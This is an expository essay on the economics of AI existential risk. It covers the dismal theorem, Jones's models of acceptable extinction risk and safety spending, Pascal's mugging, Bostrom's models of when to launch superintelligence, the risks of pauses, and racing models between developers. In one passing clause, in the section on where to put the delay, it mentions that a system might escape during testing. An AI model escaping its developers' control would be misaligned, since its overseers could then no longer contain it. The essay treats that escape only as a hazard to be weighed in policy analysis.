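The size and probability of the loss cancel out, because they multiply the harm from acting late and the harm from acting wrongly by the same amount. A chooser who could combine the two precautions should buy both at once, since another 12 is trivial next to an expected loss of 1,000.

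### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought some losses were too extreme for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he derived what economists call the dismal theorem. Under its premises, society's expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite value.

One premise is that data are limited. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. A planner who estimates the width from a finite number of observations has to allow for the chance that it is much larger than the data suggest. The planner's forecast then follows a Student t-distribution, which gives extreme outcomes more weight than a normal distribution does.

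This leads to the premise of a fat tail. Let z be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. Under a normal distribution, the probability density of a very large fall shrinks like e^(−z²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the curve. Under the t-distribution, it shrinks only like a power of z, such as 1/z⁴. More data raise the exponent, but Weitzman notes that Bayesian learning, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, never makes the tail thin.

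The remaining premise is unbounded disutility. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and in the usual utility function its value is proportional to c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. A fall of z therefore multiplies that value by e^(ηz), without limit as consumption approaches zero. To find the average value of an extra unit in the future, the planner has to add up

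∫ e^(ηz) × z^(−4) dz,

which is infinite, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. The planner should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends mostly on that minimum. With η = 2, lowering the minimum from 1 percent of today's consumption to 0.01 percent multiplies the contribution of the very worst case by 625, and nobody has data about either level.

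William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concludes that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in a wide range of cases. Nordhaus (2010) explains that these conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and the degree of risk aversion. Both matter because the integral is finite if the tail is thin, as it is for a normal distribution, or if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

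For AI, that limit is the weaker of the two premises. Extinction is an enormous loss, but people accept small risks of death for money or convenience, so they do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Someone could still insist that extinction is infinitely worse than a single death. But if acting now and waiting both leave some chance of extinction, both would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation couldn't rank them.

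Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its particulars, and those basic ideas carry over to AI. An analyst who, for convenience, picks a thin-tailed distribution or a low ceiling on damage may have determined the conclusion without noticing.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

The benefits of AI may be extreme too. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for those benefits. The choice in his paper is whether to use AI, so waiting means holding it back.

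In the simpler of his two models, using AI for a year raises consumption by g = 10 percent but has a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for an average American today, whose year of life is worth $250,000 and who consumes about $40,000. If δ is 1 percent, the planner should use AI until v reaches 10.

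How long this takes depends on γ, the relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption declines. With γ = 1, v rises slowly, and the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, with about a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the benefit declines faster, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner should not use AI at all for either value of γ, because 2 percent × 6 is already more than 10 percent.

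Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at launch. The table shows the largest risk a planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit. But Jones points out that longer lives are measured in the same units as extinction risk, so their value does not decline as people get richer. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk may therefore be about whether AI would cure diseases or only make people richer.

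The table applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further, and his formula implies that even a small improvement is worth waiting for. With γ = 2, no effect on mortality and a risk of 4 percent, launching now is better than never launching, since the risk is below the cut-off of 4.9 percent. But waiting a year is better still if it would lower the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. A year without fast growth is a small loss compared with the whole future that the launch puts at risk. The loss would be larger if AI could have saved people who died during the delay.

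A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author reported that, because of an error, the original code had not always found the best pause length. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal for some parameter values.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds much lower cut-offs. In its main case, relative risk aversion is 1.5, impatience is 3 percent a year, and growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year once AI takes over the main decisions. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The cut-off rises to 45 percent if relative risk aversion is 1.

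The 0.28 percent cut-off depends heavily on how the paper values life. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, the level at which its utility function is zero. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the cut-off would be about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner describe their risk aversion as realistic, but at Jones's consumption figure, it makes a year of life worth about $17 million, far more than governments use.

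One defence of such a high value is that extinction may be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, which would justify lower cut-offs.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If AI will be built anyway, the planner can still pay for preparation. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. This calculation counts only people alive today.

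What they should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, spending x lowers the risk of extinction to

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Each line of the table changes one of these assumptions.

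| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5 |

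In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. More effective spending can reduce the total amount spent, because a smaller amount achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

In some cases the best amount to spend is zero. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years available, and then by the value of removing that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the planner should spend nothing. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

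Nobody knows these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them. Each simulation finds the best amount for someone who already knows the inputs, while a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not quite a recommendation. A government would also gain from finding out early whether safety spending works. The model can't measure how much, because it treats the whole period before the danger as a single step, with no chance to learn and adjust.

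Growiec and Prettner instead ask what share of its consumption society should give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely. They use a relative risk aversion of 1 because higher values imply that society should give up almost everything or not build AI at all. The next table shows their results for 30 percent growth.

| Impatience, per year | To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction | To remove certain extinction in 100 years |
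|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 3% | 87% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 27% |

The planner's impatience matters little when the danger is immediate, because extinction would take the present as well as the future. It matters far more when extinction is a century away, because discounting then shrinks most of the loss.

In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, people would be back at today's standard of living within about seven years, even if the planner gave up 87 percent of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. Their percentages are an upper limit on what safety is worth rather than a research budget, because no known measure would remove the risk completely. Jones's lower figures are a better guide to spending because they allow for money that achieves little.

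### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published two years later, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal doubts the promise, but the mugger can always raise the reward until paying has the higher expected value. In the two-date example, someone might demand 12 to prevent a loss of a trillion. If the chooser believes there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 1,000, which is more than the 12 demanded.

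In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a prize is better than any modest certain benefit, provided the prize is large enough. Critics sometimes accuse work on AI risk of fanaticism, particularly when it appeals to the trillions of people who might live in the future.

The best reply is that the case for precaution does not depend on tiny probabilities. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are far higher than the chance of a house fire, which people routinely insure against. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk and counts only people already alive. This does not answer the objection for someone who puts the risk at one in a billion. It also ignores that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular precaution prevents the disaster, which may be tiny for a single donor even if the risk is 10 percent. But a single vote or one taxpayer's share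 of a flood barrier is also very unlikely to change the outcome, and these can be worthwhile because many people contribute and many benefit.

A simple way to avoid the mugging is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 10,000, but the answer then depends on how the chooser divides up the risk. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is about one in 70,000 on any given day. A government that applied the threshold each day would ignore the risk for the whole ten years.

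The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas have shown that rejecting fanaticism altogether also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose the chooser can prevent a loss of 100 for certain. It seems better to have a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a loss many times larger, and better again to lower the chance by another thousandth of itself in return for a similar increase in the stakes. After 10,000 such steps, the chance of success is about one in 22,000. Anyone who would still rather prevent the loss of 100 must either hold that at some point no increase in the stakes can make up for a slightly lower chance of success, or deny that a chain of improvements is an improvement overall.

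A more practical defence is to assign lower probabilities to larger claimed losses. A mugger who raises the threatened loss from a million to a trillion has provided no new evidence and has made the story less believable. If the probability falls faster than the loss rises, the expected loss shrinks. This works against muggers, who can name any number they like, but it is less relevant to extinction from AI, where the size of the loss comes from the number of people on Earth.

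Fanaticism can also favour building AI. In Jones's model with γ at or below 1, the prospect of immediate infinite consumption justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring higher values of γ. Someone who rejects extreme arguments for restraint should also reject this argument for building AI.

### Choosing without a probability

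Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same circumstances. The table shows both rules applied to the original two-date example, with perfect later evidence. The expected costs assume a probability of 0.2 and h = 0.3.

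| | Risk unreal | Real, late action works | Real, late action fails | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for evidence | 0 | 12 | 100 | 7.68 | 100 | 88 |
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 88 |

Expected value favours waiting, while the other two rules favour acting now. Those two would favour acting now even if h were one in a million, because they ignore how likely late action is to fail. New evidence also has little effect on them. Evidence that lowered the probability of harm from 20 percent to 1 percent would change neither recommendation. With a loss of 10,000 and a probability of 0.2 percent, none of the three recommendations changes.

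The worst-outcome rule is also fragile. Suppose there is some chance that the risk is real and no precaution works. The loss from acting now could then reach 112, while the loss from never acting can't exceed 100, so never acting is the better choice under the rule. Minimising regret still leads to acting, because the regret from wasting 12 is small.

But adding a possibility can also reverse the result of the regret rule. If the precaution is restraint, someone might add the possibility that unrestrained AI would prevent a pandemic with a loss of 100. Acting now could then lead to a loss of 112 when the other options lead to none, which is a larger regret than 88. Someone following either rule would now choose not to act at once. To use either one, the chooser has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to list, and that is a judgement about probability.

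A compromise is to use a range of probabilities and minimise the highest expected cost within it. Suppose the loss is 10,000 and the chooser can say only that its probability is between 0.01 and 1 percent. Acting now costs 12 at any probability in that range. Waiting has its highest expected cost at 1 percent, so under this rule the chooser waits only if h is below about 0.12. With a single estimate of 0.5 percent, near the middle of the range, the chooser would wait at any h below about 0.24. The rule is more cautious than expected value, but new evidence can still change the choice. If research showed that the probability was at most 0.1 percent, the chooser could wait whatever the value of h.

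## Choosing a launch date when delay and haste both cost lives

In Jones's model of a single launch, a planner should hold back a powerful AI system for another year if that would make extinction even slightly less likely. This leaves open how many years to wait. Each year of delay gives safety researchers more time, but people die of old age and disease in the meantime, and another catastrophe may come first.

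### The launch rule

Bostrom summarises a minimal model of this choice, which Binder published in 2021. A planner will launch the AI once and controls the date. Until then, there is a constant background hazard of m a year. The launch itself causes a catastrophe with probability P, and safety research lowers P at a proportional rate of k a year. A successful launch also ends the background hazard. If the planner launches after t years, the chance that everything goes well is

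e^(−mt) × (1 − P), with P = P₀e^(−kt),

where P₀ is the risk of launching today. The background hazard is a state risk, which builds up during the wait, and P is a step risk.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer. Research lowers the launch risk by kP a year. The background hazard meanwhile removes a share m of the chance of success, so it costs m(1 − P) a year. The planner should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when they are equal, which happens when

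P = m/(m + k).

The background hazard depends on whose survival the planner cares about. A person with a life expectancy of 40 years faces a hazard of about 1/40, or 0.025. For civilisation, the hazard is the chance of extinction from causes other than the launch, set at 0.001 in the table for illustration. The starting risk is 50 percent.

| Rate of safety progress, k | Individual (m = 0.025) | Civilisation (m = 0.001) |
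|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch at once, at 50% risk | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% |
| 0.1 | Wait 9.2 years, launch at 20% | Wait 39 years, launch at 1% |
| 0.5 | Wait 4.7 years, launch at 5% | Wait 11 years, launch at 0.2% |

If research is very slow, the individual should accept a 50 percent risk immediately. Another year of research would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, while the background hazard would add 1.25 points. Very fast research also makes the wait short, because the risk soon becomes small. The individual's longest wait is about 9.3 years, when the research rate k is about 0.08.

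The exact date often matters less than these figures suggest. With k at 0.1, launching today gives the individual a 50 percent chance of a good outcome, and launching on the best date gives 64 percent. Launching four years too early or six years too late still gives about 61 percent.

The rule treats every success as equally good and gives no value to life before the launch. It assumes that research makes steady progress and that the background hazard never changes, although weaker AI systems might raise it during the wait. It also leaves out tests that might reveal how dangerous the system is, so a planner who is unsure of the starting risk can simply use its average.

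### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) fills some of these gaps. It takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective also counts future generations, whose existence may depend on what we do.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like having dangerous surgery for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. The patient may die during surgery, but will die before long without it. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

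His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as the probability of failure is below

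1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent.

This threshold depends mainly on the assumption of 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Jones's cut-offs were far lower partly because he assumed much smaller gains in lifespan.

The 97 percent threshold ignores the option of waiting until the launch is safer, so it does not mean that a planner should launch at a 97 percent risk. It also comes from averaging two very unequal outcomes, a 97 percent chance of immediate death and a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years. Many people would refuse that gamble, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. His later models use mild risk aversion from health economics (a coefficient of 0.26),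 which would lower the threshold to about 93 percent. A coefficient of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 percent.

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could be interpreted more generally as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simple model would also justify a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. A patient's willingness to accept a risky operation does not entitle anyone to kill most patients to cure the others. The calculation adds up years of life without accounting for rights or consent.

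The threshold concerns extinction rather than misalignment. Bostrom thinks people could tolerate an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. But some outcomes could be worse than death. In the online comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader worries that powerful people will align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. If there is a 20 percent chance of a 1,400-year life that is as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 57 percent.

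### How long existing people should wait

When the planner can choose the date, Bostrom's basic model is very close to the launch rule. The planner should launch when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the yearly mortality hazard before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the hazard after a successful one (1/1,400). The table shows some of the waiting times that Bostrom reports, where safety progress is the percentage by which the risk falls each year.

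| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% a year | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years in the top right cell. A reader noticed the misprint, and the formula gives 31.4.)

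Most of the waits are under ten years, but the launch can still be risky. In a version of the model with discounting, better lives after the launch and mild risk aversion, a planner who starts at 50 percent risk and makes 10 percent progress a year launches when the risk is about 21 percent. With 50 percent progress a year, the risk at launch is about 4 percent.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. The next table assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

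| Discount rate | Wait if life is as good after the launch as before | Wait if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If the only benefit is a longer life, most of it lies centuries ahead, so an impatient planner gives it little weight and cares more about not killing people in the next few decades. If life also becomes much better right after the launch, the same planner wants that improvement soon. But with a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, no improvement, however large, justifies launching at once if the risk is above about 34 percent, because the planner is more likely to get it by waiting.

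The constant mortality hazard overstates the harm of waiting. At 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million of the 8 billion people alive today would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent. People have 40 years left on average, but most will die later than a constant hazard implies. A hazard that starts at 0.78 percent and rises steadily can give the same 40-year average. With that hazard, a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, the launch rule gives a wait of about 13 years instead of 9.2.

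The best date also differs between people. With the same starting risk and k, someone with a life expectancy of ten years should want the launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12.5 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the argument for a later launch on the grounds that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. Much of what makes old age bad, he says, would disappear if medicine could restore people's health. Hospital patients over 80 also valued their remaining time highly in one study, where more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

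### Where to put the delay

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects fast progress just after AGI arrives, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

One of his eight scenarios has the following rates.

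| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is available | 5 years | 5% |
| First work on the real system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next stage | 1 year | 25% |
| Next stage | 5 years | 5% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% |

If the planner can't change when AGI arrives, the best policy is to pause after it arrives, for 1.3 years if today's risk is 50 percent and for about nine months if it is 20 percent. These pauses last until the fast research is largely or completely finished.

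If the planner can also speed up AGI development, and today's risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best policy in this scenario is to skip the first five years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the general idea of moving quickly at first and then slowing down.

Hurrying gives up five years of early safety research. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the risk at launch is 26 percent if the planner hurries and 20 percent otherwise. At Bostrom's mortality rate, hurrying still gives an existing person a better chance of living to see a successful launch, 72 percent compared with 68. With the more realistic death rates above, hurrying is slightly worse, 73 percent compared with 75. Discounting and the prospect of a better life still favour speed, but the case for it is weaker than it is with Bostrom's figures.

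The recommended pause also depends on being able to keep a dangerous system safely out of use while people study it. In Gan's scenario, a pause that late would be very dangerous. Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous once AGI is close, for example because AI has made biological weapons easier to produce. Doubling the mortality hazard shortens most pauses slightly or leaves them unchanged, but a system that might escape during testing could raise the hazard by much more.

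Tests can improve on any fixed date. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know the starting risk and treats seven values from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely. Each time research has lowered the risk by a fifth, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario in the table, testing raises the average wait after AGI arrives from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, with no wait for AGI and faster later progress, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. The planner is better off in both cases because it can launch earlier after good results and hold off after bad ones.

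### Preferences beyond one's own survival

Readers of Bostrom's paper objected most strongly to its moral starting point. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people care about more than how long and how well they live. They may want their children to be happy, or the world to continue, or to live in a world they can understand. He also thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's right to decide, because in the model a planner adds up everyone's welfare and decides for them.

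Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a reasonable morality, so its implications are worth working out, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. Concern for children favours a later launch, and concern for elderly parents an earlier one. He also thought that AI might help people understand the world, and that the analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not written.

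That omission matters because other people survive when a patient dies in surgery, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone. The commenter habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. He also complained that the paper's conclusion calls surgery the right analogy without repeating that this holds only from a person-affecting perspective.

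Bostrom answered that the subtitle makes the restriction clear, and that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on amenities for people today than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

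Even limited concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best purely selfish wait is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people give up a tenth of that, they can wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The extra wait lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The same sacrifice allowed a wait of at least four years for every combination of starting risk and safety progress in Bostrom's basic table.

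In this model, a planner who cares mainly about existing people can still achieve most of the reduction in risk, provided the planner also gives some weight to those who come after them. The model doesn't show that people would accept a sacrifice as large as 112 years.

### Counting future generations

From an impersonal perspective, deaths during the wait matter, but extinction matters far more because it also prevents all later lives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technological development can be best from this perspective if they make existential catastrophe less likely.

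The launch rule shows how long such delays might be. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, the planner should wait 39 years if the background hazard of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and 17 years if it is 1 percent. If the only hazard is from natural causes, the wait is about 107 years at a rate of one in 870,000 a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite as an upper limit. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, a planner who weighs existing people's chance of reaching a successful launch equally with humanity's would wait between 16 and 17 years.

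An impersonal planner also views hurrying differently. In Bostrom's scenario with five years until AGI, a starting risk of 50 percent and a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving if the planner skips those years and a 79 percent chance if the planner doesn't, with the 1.3-year pause after AGI arrives included in both cases. The best pause for this planner would be about 66 years.

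That figure assumes that nothing goes wrong in 66 years during which AGI exists but nobody deploys it, and that research still lowers the risk by 2 percent a year at the end, so it should not be taken as a recommendation. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best pause falls to about 5.5 years. An impersonal planner therefore has as much reason to study the risk of the pause as the risk of the launch.

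### Medical progress without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Several readers objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, in which case existing people could wait much longer for it. One asked why Bostrom had not estimated the probability of such a breakthrough over the next few decades and included it in the main calculation.

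He does examine a breakthrough that lowers mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old when AGI arrives. In the scenario with five years until AGI and a starting risk of 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause lengthens from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

The treatment does not have to exist yet. If people were confident that medicine would cut the death rate by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rate.

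Bostrom thinks this kind of breakthrough is more likely if AGI is decades away, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take a long time. That is a reasonable answer if AGI is five years away, but it is less convincing if AGI is 10 or 20 years away, when the forecast should include the chance of major medical progress.

In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits acceptable. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he saw as another reason to pause late rather than early. A reader also suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thought existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but few people use them.

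### Pauses that go wrong

In the models, a planner can set the launch date freely, but Bostrom warns that trying to set it may do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. If the pause exempts national security, development may move into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be dangerously abrupt when development resumes. Enforcing a long pause might require a powerful system of surveillance and control.

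He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. People may keep putting off a frightening decision, and whoever is in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even as others die.

The launch rule can include the danger that a pause becomes permanent, since a permanent ban would deprive existing people of the benefits of superintelligence almost as surely as dying first would. If each year of delay brings a 5 percent chance of this, m rises from 0.025 to about 0.075. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, the best wait falls from 9.2 years to 1.5. People who want a longer pause therefore have good reason to want credible rules for ending it.

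These warnings describe possibilities, and Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are. He acknowledges that calls for a pause could do good even if they fail, for example by attracting money to safety research. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. For the same reason it may be very short, and Bostrom estimates that today's leader is only a few months ahead.

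## Rivals who may act first

The planner who chose a launch date in the previous section had no competitors. A real developer that delays an AI system to make it safer gives its rivals time to launch theirs. The value of waiting to launch therefore depends on what the rivals do in the meantime.

### Preemption

In the widget example, building the factory at once was worth 100, and waiting a year for news about the price was worth 295. Suppose a second firm could build the same factory, and the market has room for only one. If the rival builds during the year, the firm that waited gets nothing. The first firm should therefore wait only if the chance that the rival builds during the year is below 195/295, or about 66 percent.

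The rival faces the same choice, and each firm would most like to build just before the other does. Preemption means acting early because a rival would otherwise act first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. If leading were more profitable, the follower would gain by moving slightly before the leader. If the second firm gets nothing, each tries to move before the other until even the first can expect almost no profit. Waiting then has no value, and firms invest as soon as the expected profit is positive.

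Competition does not always have this effect. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt the technology late. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) works out when both firms delay in a race for a patent. Each firm can start a research project at a fixed cost, and the first to make the discovery wins the patent, whose value fluctuates over time. Discoveries come at random, so a firm that starts second can still win.

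The table applies her formulas to invented numbers, with a discount rate of 5 percent and no trend in the patent's value. The last two columns show the patent value at which firms start, as a multiple of the research cost.

| Yearly fluctuations in the patent's value | Average time one project needs | Firm with no rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 2.3 | First at 1.3, second at 3.0 |
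| 50% | 5 years | 5.3 | Both at 9.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 4.5 | First at 1.1, second at 2.9 |

In the top row, preemption removes most of the value of waiting, since a lone project would break even at 1.25. In the middle row, the two rivals wait longer than a firm with no rival would. If either started, the other would have to respond before it lost the patent, so the head start would be short and both would give up a valuable option. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

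Racing is also an equilibrium in the middle row, with the first firm starting at 1.7 and the second at 4.5. A firm starts that early only because it fears that its rival will. Both firms would do better by waiting, so Weeds considers the late start the more reasonable outcome to expect. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* shows that when two firms compete in a growing market and demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together, at the date that is best for society.

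In the bottom row, a project takes only a year on average, so whoever moves first is much more likely to win, and the waiting equilibrium disappears. For AI, the case for mutual delay is therefore stronger at the start of a long research programme, when a rival can still catch up, than when a finished system is ready to launch and might give its owner a lasting advantage.

### Cutting corners to win

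The firms in Weeds's model risk only their own money, but in an AI race the winner's system might also cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

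A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures the enmity between teams. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's skill, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if every team's skill is known to all. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to neglect safety. With five teams, the risk is 60 percent if nobody knows any team's skill and about 67 percent in the other two cases.

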